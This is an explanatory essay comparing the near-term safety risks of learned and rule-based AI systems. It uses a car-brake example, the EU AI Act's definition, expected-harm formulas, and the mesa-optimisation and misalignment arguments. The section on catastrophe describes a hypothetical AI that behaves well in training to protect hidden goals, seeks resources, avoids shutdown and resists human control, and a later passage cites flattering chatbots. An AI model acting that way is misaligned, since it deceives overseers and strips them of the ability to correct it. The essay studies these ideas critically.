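# Learned and rule-based AI systems: how much each contributes to near-term safety risk

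## What the two kinds of system are, and what comparing their risks means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people associate with judgement, such as spotting a pedestrian or scoring a loan application. Engineers build it in two broad ways. A *rule-based system* follows explicit conditions and instructions that people wrote. A *learned system*'s behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a computer fitted to data. *Deep learning*, which fits neural networks with many layers, is the branch of learning behind today's language models and most machine vision. Rule-based systems belong to an older and wider family, *symbolic AI*, which represents knowledge in symbols and logic. It also includes planners (programs that search for a sequence of actions) and even programs that learn rules.

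People who study the harms of these systems disagree about which kind deserves more worry in the near term. Some hold that learning is the distinctive danger, because nobody can tell what a trained network aims at by inspecting it, and because it may behave differently when conditions change. Others reply that symbolic systems share the problem, that ordinary software and the institutions running it do more damage, or that misuse and human error far outweigh everything else. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from using "AI" for different things and "riskier" for different quantities. A toy example helps clarify both terms.

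### One brake, built twice

Take an automatic emergency brake for a car. An engineer could write the whole thing in one line, with $d$ for the distance to the obstacle in metres and $v$ for the closing speed in metres per second:

$$\text{brake if } \frac{d}{v} < 2 \text{ seconds}$$

The ratio is the time to collision, the time left before contact if neither party changes speed. A car 30 metres from a stationary lorry and approaching at 10 metres per second has three seconds, so the brake stays off. At 20 metres per second it has 1.5 seconds, and the brake comes on. Real automatic brakes follow roughly this rule. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (Khayyat, Arrigoni and Cheli, 2021) describes time to collision as the most widely used index of crash risk and gives 2 seconds as the usual threshold. The commercial brake modelled in the paper,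 which watches for vehicles crossing at junctions, triggers at 1.5 seconds and works only between 5 and 60 km/h.

The engineer wants fewer crashes, but the code's *specified objective* (the goal, score or rule that the builders wrote down or trained on) is the inequality, which stands in for that aim. Anyone who reads the rule can see exactly what the car will do and, with a little effort, what the rule leaves out. For example, if the car follows one metre behind another at the same speed, the closing speed is zero, the time to collision is infinite, and the brake does not engage.

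Ice is a more interesting omission. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car needs $v^2/(2\mu g)$ metres, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. The rule starts braking at a distance of $2v$. So it brakes early enough only when

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \le 2v, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad v \le 4\mu g .$$

With typical friction values of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.1 for ice, the limit is about 113 km/h on dry asphalt and 14 km/h on ice. A car doing 72 km/h on that ice would start braking 40 metres from the lorry, need 204 metres to stop, and hit the lorry at roughly 65 km/h. (This assumes that the brakes act instantly, which makes the rule look safer than it is.) If the rule's author never thought about ice, the crash is a case of *brittleness*, which means that a rule-based system fails where its authors did not foresee the need for a rule.

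The rule is easy to correct on paper, but the corrected version needs a friction value that is harder to get. Khayyat and colleagues describe a version that replaces the fixed 2 seconds with $v/(2\mu g)$, so that the car brakes earlier on slippery roads. Someone has to supply the friction coefficient $\mu$, which this version treats as a fixed parameter. The smart tyre in their study can measure friction, but only after braking has begun.

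The derivation above is also a simple example of *verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for all inputs in a stated range. *Assurance* is the broader body of evidence, from proofs to track tests, that a builder offers to show that a system is safe enough to use.

Now build the same brake by learning. The engineers collect $n$ driving scenes. Each scene has an input $x_i$, say a camera image plus radar readings, and a label $y_i$ that a person attached: 1 if the car ought to brake, 0 if not. They choose a neural network $f_\theta$, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$ (its weights), and a computer searches for the values that make the average penalty as small as possible:

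$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The penalty $\ell$ is large when the network's output disagrees with the label. On the road, the car brakes whenever the output passes some cut-off, perhaps 0.5. People still wrote the labels, the penalty and the cut-off, but the objective they specified is now agreement with the labels on the recorded scenes. The finished file contains millions of numbers, none of them marked "distance" or "two seconds".

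The formula for $L$ does not determine what those numbers track. Suppose that in nearly every scene labelled "brake", the vehicle ahead had its brake lights on. A network that responds to red lights growing larger in the image would then score about as well on $L$ as one that responds to an approaching collision. The *pursued objective* is the goal that best explains what a system does, whether or not its builders specified it. It is an *opaque objective* when nobody can identify it by reading the code or the weights.

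The difference appears when the car meets a broken-down lorry whose lights have failed. *Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it meets in use, and engineers call the unlit lorry an *out-of-distribution* input. The brake may fail to respond to the lorry. It may also brake smoothly and on time for every red shop sign. This second fault is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learned system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *specification gaming*, by contrast, a system satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, a brake scored only on avoiding collisions could get a perfect score by never letting the car move.

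The learned brake can still be the better one. If some of the training scenes show icy roads, with suitable labels, the network may brake earlier on ice even though no engineer wrote down a friction formula. Learned collision warnings have existed for years; *A real-time warning system for rear-end collision based on random forest classifier* (2018) describes one that pools the votes of many decision trees. More recently, *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) reports that its neural system warned drivers an average of 2.8 seconds before danger, against 2.1 for an improved time-to-collision rule. The learned warnings also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds against 0.5. Earlier warnings are not always safer, since Khayyat and colleagues mention that drivers became desensitised to a Mazda system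 that warned too readily.

Inputs that nobody planned for also turn up on real roads. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes tests suggesting that clothing that makes pedestrians conspicuous to drivers may keep automatic braking systems from detecting them. The motoring association AAA got more mixed results at night, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. Track tests record what the car did, but we can't tell from them alone whether a fault lay in a sensor, a hand-written filter or a trained detector, and a production car may well contain all three.

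### Where the line blurs

A system of that last kind, which combines learned parts with hand-written rules, is called a *hybrid system*. Hybrids are not the only systems that are hard to classify as learned or rule-based. An engineer might pick the "2" in the one-line brake from experience. But the developers of the 2018 random-forest warning system also used a learning method to find the critical threshold for time to collision. A brake with a number found that way would have the same form and be just as readable, even though the number, the only part of the rule that matters, came from data.

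Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, sort such cases into five levels according to how much of a system's behaviour the data determine. At Level 0 people fix everything. At Level 1 people fix the formula and the data determine the numbers in it. At Level 2 the data also determine which options are used from a list people made beforehand. At Level 3 the data determine the structure itself, either as explicit rules (3a) or implicitly, for instance by comparing each new case with its nearest recorded neighbours (3b). At Level 4, which includes deep networks, the data determine even the features in which the system represents its input. The brake could be at almost any level. With a hand-picked threshold of 2 it is at Level 0, and with a fitted threshold it is at Level 1. It would be at Level 3a if a program derived a tree of conditions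 from the driving scenes ("if closing speed exceeds 12.4 and the gap is under 31, brake"), and it is at Level 4 if it uses the network.

The decision tree shows that people can read rules that nobody wrote. Authorship and legibility usually go together, and arguments about AI risk tend to conflate them. A person can inspect a short learned rule more easily than a hand-written program of a million lines. However, a hand-written rule usually has an author who can explain why the number is 31, whereas for a learned rule there is only the data to consult.

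Credit scoring shows how little the distinction can matter to the applicant. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each attribute, such as income band or late payments, and adds them up. If officials choose the points by judgement, the result is a *hand-set* score, which is a rule even though it looks statistical. Poretschkin and Naeven built two more elaborate scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, a tree-building algorithm divided each attribute into bands and an automatic procedure chose which attributes to keep. For the other, people chose the bands and attributes by hand, using statistics as a guide. In both, the computer fitted the final weights by logistic regression, a standard way to turn a weighted sum into a probability.

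The two cards were nearly alike. For late payments of 30 to 59 days, the bands were the same and the points differed by at most one. A common measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, was 0.8517 for the largely automatic card and 0.8502 for the manual one. Yet the cards are far apart on the ladder, at 3a and Level 1. This is a single dataset with ten attributes, and both builders worked under the same constraints, so one should not expect the same convergence from a vision network. Still, the result shows that how a system was built can reveal very little about how it will treat people.

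### A line drawn in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate ..." such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it counts both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI. The latter work from knowledge that people have encoded.

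Those two halves of the recital pull against each other, since people also define the rules in an expert system (a program that applies specialists' encoded knowledge to new cases). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were supposed to help. On objectives they do. The Commission treats an explicit objective as one the developer encodes directly, and an implicit one as a goal that an observer may deduce from behaviour and that may arise from the training data, which comes close to the contrast between specified and pursued objectives. On rules the guidelines are harder to follow:

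- Paragraph 39 includes expert systems, with early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. Paragraph 55 refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".
- Paragraph 39 also includes "search and optimisation methods". Paragraph 48 excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which is a search method: it looks ahead through possible moves on the assumption that the opponent will choose the best reply.
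- Paragraph 42 excludes certain uses of linear and logistic regression on the ground that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Under recital 12, the capacity to infer is precisely what goes beyond basic data processing.

Critics found the guidelines unclear at once. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed to the clash over regression and argued that a regression model making decisions about people is still covered by the law. It also criticised the suggestion that long use indicates basic processing, and the exclusion of some simple predictors "due to its performance". The law blog Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples, and read the guidelines as excluding basic rules and including complex ones, whoever wrote the rules. Poretschkin and Naeven, who take a technical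 approach, call the explanations "a bit confusing" and conclude that Level 0 is certainly outside the definition, Levels 3 and 4 are inside, and Levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

A partial defence is that recital 12 could be read as separating programs that execute fixed steps from programs that chain many rules together and reach conclusions nobody wrote individually. That reading would justify the treatment of expert systems but not of the chess program, which also works out moves that nobody wrote down, so the criticism mostly stands. Practitioners had trouble with the definition even before the guidelines existed. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of one large company used a web tool to classify systems under the Act, and they often found it hard to tell whether a system met the definition.

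The guidelines were still current in October 2026, when the European Commission's *AI Act* web page directed readers to them. The Commission published them in February 2025 and, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), had approved but not formally adopted them by late April. It formally adopted them on 29 July 2025, with the passages that ICCL had attacked still in the text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(1) unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products,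 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

On the most natural reading, the legal definition covers the trained brake but not the one-line brake, although both do the same job in the same car. AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, a joint civil-society statement from before the guidelines, warned that a developer could escape the law by recasting an AI system as rules, even if its function and risks stayed the same. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) discusses 2025 work by Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana, who worry that public registers built on this definition would omit deterministic scoring and eligibility systems. A researcher who counted harms from such a register would find that learned systems caused most of them, partly because the register left out the rule-based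 ones.

### What counts as harm

The Act is more useful on risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, regardless of the technique a system uses. Under Article 3(49), an incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

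A comparison of the safety risks of rules and learning should cover financial and legal harm as well as death and injury, when that harm is severe or reaches very many people. A narrower definition would leave out Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used a simple income-averaging calculation to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients on a huge scale. A single wrong bill that the sender corrects the next day would not count. *Near-term* risk comes from systems in use now or likely to be in use within a few years, and it can include very large harms. An *incident* is a reported event in which a system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Plenty of harm is never reported to anyone who records it, so it is missing from incident lists.

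Including many kinds of harm makes risk harder to total, because deaths, lost homes and unlawful debts have no common unit. Any single total depends on how someone chose to weight them, so it is often more honest to report a separate total for each kind of harm. Counting incidents also involves a choice of weights, because it gives a fatal crash and a wrongful bill equal weight.

### Two questions that sound like one

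With harm defined, "which kind of system is riskier?" still has two readings. One concerns *total contribution*: how much harm each kind of system causes in the world as it stands. For each system $i$, multiply the number of uses $N_i$ by the chance of failure per use $p_i$ and the average harm per failure $h_i$, then add up:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i N_i \, p_i \, h_i$$

The other reading concerns the *difference the technique makes* when task and setting stay the same. Give a learned system (L) and a rule-based one (R) the same $N$ cases, and the extra harm from choosing learning is

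$$\Delta = N\,(p_L h_L - p_R h_R).$$

The answers can conflict. A benefits agency might apply a hand-written rule to 100 million payments a year and suspend any that fail it, while one of its offices tests a learned fraud screen on 100,000 payments. If a wrongful suspension costs the claimant €500 under either system, and the learned screen is ten times as likely to suspend a payment wrongly, then the screen is riskier per payment. But the rule causes 100 times the total losses, because the agency uses it a thousand times as often.

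| | Uses per year | Chance of failure per use | Failures per year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, as the agency uses it | 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | €500,000 |
| Learned screen, as the agency uses it | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | €5,000 |
| Learned screen on the rule's caseload | 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | €5,000,000 |

The rule causes a hundred times as much harm as the learned screen, but replacing the rule with the learned screen would increase the harm tenfold. An auditor looking for where claimants are being harmed now should start with the rule, while a manager choosing which system to buy needs the last row of the table. People who call learning distinctively dangerous are usually talking about $p$ and $h$ for a given job. Those who emphasize the risks of ordinary software are often talking about $N$.

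The formula leaves out some things, including whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean a thousand scattered mistakes every year, or an error that occurs once a century and hits one payment in a thousand, affecting 100,000 people at once. The expected harm is the same, but few people would consider the two equally bad. Clustered failures are a concern for both rule-based and learned systems, because identical copies of either kind have the same faults.

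The sum also counts only failures. IIHS found in earlier research that automatic braking for pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, so a system that misses some people in reflective jackets may still leave the roads safer than no automatic braking. To calculate $\Delta$ fairly, we have to weigh the harm each system prevents against the harm it causes.

Holding the task fixed is also harder in practice than in the algebra. Companies tend to use learning where nobody can write adequate rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, and those jobs would produce more failures under any method. A raw comparison of failure rates therefore counts the difficulty of the jobs against learning. Holding $N$ constant can bias the comparison the other way. If learning makes it cheap to automate decisions that people used to make one at a time, it increases $N$, and that increase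 is part of the effect the comparison was meant to measure.

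## The view that learned systems pose a distinctive danger

A learned brake that stops smoothly for every red shop sign does the wrong thing well, and its engineers could not have discovered the fault by reading its weights. People who regard learning as a distinctive danger worry that far more capable systems could have the same fault. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training selects a system for how it behaves on the training data.
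2. Many different internal goals would produce that behaviour equally well.
3. Nobody can read from the weights which of those goals the system has.
4. When conditions change, goals that agreed in training call for different actions.
5. A capable system then pursues the wrong goal competently.

According to the argument from opaque objectives, if all five premises hold, a system can pass its tests and then do skilful harm that no one could have predicted by inspecting its code.

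### How a system could acquire a goal nobody gave it

Most of the argument's concepts come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. The paper defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Ordinary image classifiers do no searching of their own either.

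Training is itself a search through possible weights, however, and it might find weights that turn the network into a second optimiser, say one that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its *mesa-objective* is the score it uses to pick plans, while the *base objective* is the score that training used to pick the network. In symbols:

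$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a complete way of choosing actions. The left-hand formula describes training, which selects the network weights $\theta$ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The right-hand formula describes a network with weights $\theta$ selecting the policy that does best by its own objective. Training scores only the resulting policy and never compares the two objectives.

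"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a network trained in mazes where the reward is 1 for reaching a door and every door happens to be red. A network that learns to go to doors and one that learns to go to red things earn identical rewards in training. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the second network reliably goes to the wrong place.

A richer training record doesn't always help determine which goal a network learns. Suppose that a lamp turns on only when a button was pressed ten seconds earlier, and that the reward depends on the lamp. A careful reader of the record could work out from the delay that the reward is for light. But a network whose goal is light and a network whose goal is button presses will press the button equally often, and because the reward they receive in training depends only on their pressing, it can't distinguish between them.

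Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect training to produce a wrong goal. More wrong goals than right ones fit the data, some of the wrong ones will be simpler, and pursuing a proxy can take much less computation. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing a toe without that calculation.

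The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because training does not draw at random from the goals that fit. Neural networks lean towards simple functions, and the intended goal is sometimes the simpler one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) mentions that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English". The paper treats the result as a sign that goals can extend well beyond the training conditions, which is good or bad depending on whether the goal is right. The second premise therefore shows that a wrong goal is possible, but how likely it is depends on which goals training favours, and counting can't determine that.

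It is also unclear which networks would plan at all. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which training ends up giving the network this much searching of its own to do:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

$P$ is the total effort that training uses, measured in bits (each bit halves the remaining options), and $N$ is the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search itself takes $f(x)$ bits. Training must divide the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits among all $N$ situations, but the network can use all $x$ bits in each one.

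If $P = 1{,}000$ and, arbitrarily, $f(x) = x^2$, then with 10 situations the best $x$ is 5, and the network's own searching supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits that go into each situation. With 50 situations the best $x$ is 25, and searching supplies 25 of 32.5 bits. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumptions are crude, but the model suggests that a brake benefits much less from internal planning than an assistant that people use for many different tasks. The researchers were certain that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers, but did not know whether future systems would.

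### Outer and inner misalignment

A learned system can end up with the wrong objective in two ways. *Outer misalignment* is a gap between what the builders want and the objective they specified. *Inner misalignment* is a gap between the specified objective and the one the trained system pursues.

Suppose a bank trains a trading system and rewards it for profit. Ngo and colleagues imagine such a system manipulating the market. That would be outer misalignment, because the system would be pursuing the profit the bank rewarded. Now suppose the bank trained the system in a rising market, where holding more shares always meant more profit, and the system keeps buying through a crash. That would be inner misalignment, because the system would keep buying even when the bank's objective of profit required it to stop.

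A hand-written rule can suffer only the outer kind. The one-line brake applies the inequality the engineer wrote. It wasn't found by searching through candidate brakes, so no second objective could have entered that way. On ice, the car follows the rule exactly, but the rule is wrong. The same is true of a hand-written planner, which searches for plans but scores them with the formula its author wrote. Programmers do make mistakes that cause a program to do something they never meant. Those mistakes are in the code for someone to find, although, as defenders of the rival view stress, finding them in a big program can be hopeless.

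Hubinger and colleagues also consider a hybrid, in which people hard-code the search and train a network only to predict the score. People then know which part of the system holds the objective, but not what the objective will be in new conditions, because the network learned the score from examples that don't determine its predictions in other cases.

For systems trained on labels, the boundary between inner and outer misalignment is less clear than the definitions suggest. The maze reward is a small program, and anyone can run it in a new maze to see what the builders asked for. But the learned brake's specified objective is agreement with the labels on recorded scenes, and perhaps none of those scenes contains an unlit lorry. If the brake ignores such a lorry, the resulting accident could be classed as outer misalignment, because nobody specified the case, or as inner misalignment, because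 the network learned about lights when the labels were about collisions. The classification depends on whether the objective includes the labels that people *would* have attached to scenes that weren't recorded.

An extra way to fail does not make learning riskier overall. Let $o$ be the chance of a failure because the specified objective was wrong. Let $i$ be the chance of a failure because the trained system does something other than what that objective asks, whether from a wrong goal or from plain incompetence. Leaving out bugs and broken hardware, a rule fails with probability $p_R = o_R$ and a learned system with probability $p_L = o_L + i_L$, so that

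$$p_L > p_R \quad \text{exactly when} \quad i_L > o_R - o_L .$$

A network trained on icy roads may have a much smaller $o$ than the one-line brake. The argument from opaque objectives gives a reason to think that $i_L$ is above zero and hard to measure in advance, but it doesn't provide a value for $i_L$ or for how much learning reduces the right-hand side.

### From misplaced goals to catastrophe

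Ngo and colleagues apply the argument to systems like today's language models, which first learn to predict text and then learn from human ratings. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation, which experimenters have produced in small game worlds, from *capability misgeneralisation*, in which a system becomes incompetent in new conditions. In a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen and another that scores the result, better predictions will usually mean fewer blunders. But if the scoring is off, better predictions also make the system more effective at reaching the wrong result. In terms of expected harm, competence can lower the chance of failure $p$ while raising the harm per failure $h$.

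Proponents of this view see three ways a system could learn the wrong goal. Human raters may make consistent mistakes, which teaches the system to be convincing. The system may also come to pursue the feedback itself, such as the recorded score. Or training may reward something that merely tends to accompany success. Many tasks go better with more resources, for example, so a system could come to seek resources for their own sake.

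Ngo and colleagues' argument that these problems could lead to catastrophe depends on further assumptions. The system must have goals that extend over long periods and into unfamiliar situations, and it must be able to tell training from deployment. Money, influence and staying switched on must also be useful to it whatever its goal is. Such a system might behave well during training to protect its goals, then stop once it is deployed. To cause a catastrophe, it would still have to defeat people's efforts to regain control. Ngo and colleagues are writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive work, which they thought might arrive within years or decades. They take no firm stance on how far existing networks already plan towards goals of their own.

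Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, take the argument furthest. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes today's AIs as "grown, not crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, much as a gardener supplies water, soil and sunlight without needing to understand DNA. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, accepts that AIs are code running on computers but holds that they violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. According to Lawfare, the book predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

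Learned systems can fairly be called "grown", since training sets their parameters. The problem arises when nobody can read the result, and the word "grown" doesn't establish that, because a short learned decision tree is also grown and anyone can read it.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the book's website, they point out that squirrels hoard nuts without any plan to pass on their genes, and that people crave sweetness, which once tracked nutrition but now often doesn't. One weakness of the analogy is that the ancestors of squirrels had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to build on, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing about what helps and harms people. Training therefore has better material to work with than evolution had, though there is no guarantee that it uses that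 material.

Their present-day example is flattery. They write that the training data do not distinguish being helpful from getting people to say the reply is helpful, and that chatbots have learned the latter, sometimes to the point of feeding a user's psychosis. This is a real near-term harm, but it does not fit well as an example of a hidden goal. If training rewarded approval, a flattering chatbot is doing what its trainers scored it on, and the misalignment is mostly outer. A hand-written rule that ranked replies by thumbs-up would also favour flattery. Showing inner misalignment would require a chatbot that keeps flattering users where its raters would have marked it down.

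The sources for this argument overlap. MIRI, which campaigns for governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, supported the research by Hubinger and colleagues. Ngo's paper lists his affiliation as OpenAI, which sells learned systems.

### Which premises near-term harm needs

Near-term harm needs much less of the argument than catastrophe does.

| Claim | For near-term harm | For catastrophe |
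|---|---|---|
| Training selects for behaviour on the training data | Needed | Needed |
| Several internal goals fit that behaviour | Several rules of thumb are enough | Needed |
| Nobody can read which one the system has | Makes harm harder to prevent | Needed, or people could catch the fault in time |
| New conditions separate them | Needed | Needed |
| The system stays competent | Optional; makes some harms worse | Needed |
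| Goals are broad, and the system hides them and gains lasting power | Not needed | Needed |

The second row suggests that the argument may not need goals at all. Hubinger and colleagues use the strictest definition of a goal, which requires an explicit objective and an internal search. By that standard, the brake that stops for shop signs has no goal, but it still stops for them. Soares uses a weaker definition in an earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He uses "caring about outcomes" only to describe behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system, and says that people know little about what passes for motivation in a language model. The notion of a pursued objective requires equally little.

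A learned system can pose a near-term risk simply because its training data leave open what it will do in new conditions and nobody can find out by inspecting it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) frames alignment in roughly this way, as a question of how patterns in data shape a model's internal structure and how both shape its behaviour on new cases.

The argument for catastrophe is harder to make without goals, because a bundle of rules of thumb has no reason to acquire money or avoid being switched off. MIRI responds in *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the extinction argument, that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". That is plausible for an agent that runs a project for weeks and has to recover from setbacks, but it doesn't apply to braking systems, credit-scoring models, or most of the other learned systems that companies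 use now.

Some people who find the catastrophic argument persuasive don't apply it to every learned system. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that aligning AI is technically hard, but it is positive about current language models. It treats learning to predict text as safer than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and warns that its reasons for comfort have been weakening. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judged that people could still understand the models of its day by directly reviewing the models' actions. Such review offers some protection, but it can't show whether a system seeks doors or red things if every door so far has been red.

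### The case from reliability

If the goals are left out, the argument comes close to a long-standing complaint from advocates of symbolic AI that learned systems are unreliable and nobody can prove otherwise. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed image networks that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Marcus thought that deep networks struggle to distinguish what is often present around snowploughs, such as snow, from what makes something a snowplough. The mechanism is the same as with the red doors, but the image network is simply making an error, not competently seeking anything.

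Advances in language models have since made much of Marcus's pessimism about comprehension and reasoning outdated. Even in 2018, he wanted to keep deep learning, with networks handling perception and symbols handling abstract reasoning. He remarked that nobody would build a web browser by training on keystrokes and screen images. He also disclosed that he had founded and run a company that used deep learning, which if anything gave him a reason not to criticize it.

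d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, explicitly rejects the idea that advanced AI is high-risk because it may take over. His concern is misinformation on a large scale with nobody accountable for it. He gives the example of a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and referred to articles that did not exist, and he argues that correcting such errors one by one will never be enough. His own field, neurosymbolic AI, combines networks with logic. Researchers extract symbolic descriptions from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, and build the results back into the network before training it further. He hopes to achieve safety through "verifiable descriptions of network modules". A proof about a description holds for the network only as far as the description is faithful, though, so the difficulty of reading a network returns as the difficulty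 of checking the extraction.

In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, the legal scholar Ludvigsen (2025) makes a stronger claim about cybersecurity. He describes symbolic AI as fully predictable and finds that it would mitigate most of the weaknesses of language models, although both kinds of system have trouble meeting basic duties to keep decisions traceable. "Fully predictable" is too strong if it means that people can foresee the output, because a chess programmer usually has to run the program to learn its next move.

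The Oxford computer scientist Ian Horrocks has the most direct commercial interest. In the full headline of *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (Horrocks, 2026), the real challenge is "proving how they think". He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which makes the rule-reasoning program RDFox. Samsung has bought the company, as Oriel College's *Oxford Semantic Technologies acquired by Samsung Electronics* reports. Computer Weekly describes simulation software that uses RDFox as a reasoning layer for self-driving vehicles, the subject of his article.

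In *Ask Ian*, an interview on the company's site that ends with a recommendation to try RDFox, Horrocks says that language models make things up when they don't know the answer. His argument deserves an answer regardless of who profits from it. He proposes having the model turn a user's question into a query, which a curated knowledge base then answers. This should reduce invented facts. But the language model still writes the query, and if the query doesn't match the user's question, the result can look just as trustworthy as if it did.

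Unreliability and hidden goals need different remedies. A curated database may stop a chatbot from inventing court cases without revealing the chatbot's goals. Even a perfect understanding of a network's goal would not stop it from misidentifying a bus. The argument about reliability is easier to test because people can count errors, and it applies to systems already in use.

Anyone who holds this view must also account for what purely symbolic systems can't yet do. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program with no neural networks and fully human-readable reasoning. It solved 13.33 per cent of a public set of abstract puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Paired with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. The two figures come from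 different sets of puzzles, but Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either part alone, and they do not want the field to return to pure symbols. The combined system loses some of the readability that made their program attractive, because its neural half is as opaque as any other network.

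## The view that symbolic systems share the danger

Some writers on AI risk doubt that symbolic systems would be easier to understand than learned ones. Some argue that the symbols in a logical model are no easier to connect to the world than neurons are. Others argue that any system able to match a large language model would be just as hard to understand. An older worry is that a system's goal might be wrong even if anyone can read it.

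### Names and what they stand for

The usual showpiece for readable AI is a causal diagram of the sort that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. In one of them, the season affects how often it rains and how often people run a sprinkler. Either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model is a product of small tables of probabilities, in which the bar means "given":

$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{sprinkler},\text{rain})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

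Suppose it rains on 10 per cent of summer days, the sprinkler independently runs on half of them, and either one always wets the pavement. The pavement is then wet on 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent of days. If it is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.1/0.55, or about 18 per cent. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain drops back to 10 per cent, because the sprinkler already explains the water. People reason about puddles in much the same way, so we can easily feel that we understand the model.

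Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this feeling comes mostly from the names, which the calculation never uses. Replace them with random strings and the model becomes

$$P(\text{qzv})\,P(\text{mrk}\mid\text{qzv})\,P(\text{tbo}\mid\text{qzv})\,P(\text{hfw}\mid\text{mrk},\text{tbo})\,P(\text{lya}\mid\text{hfw})$$

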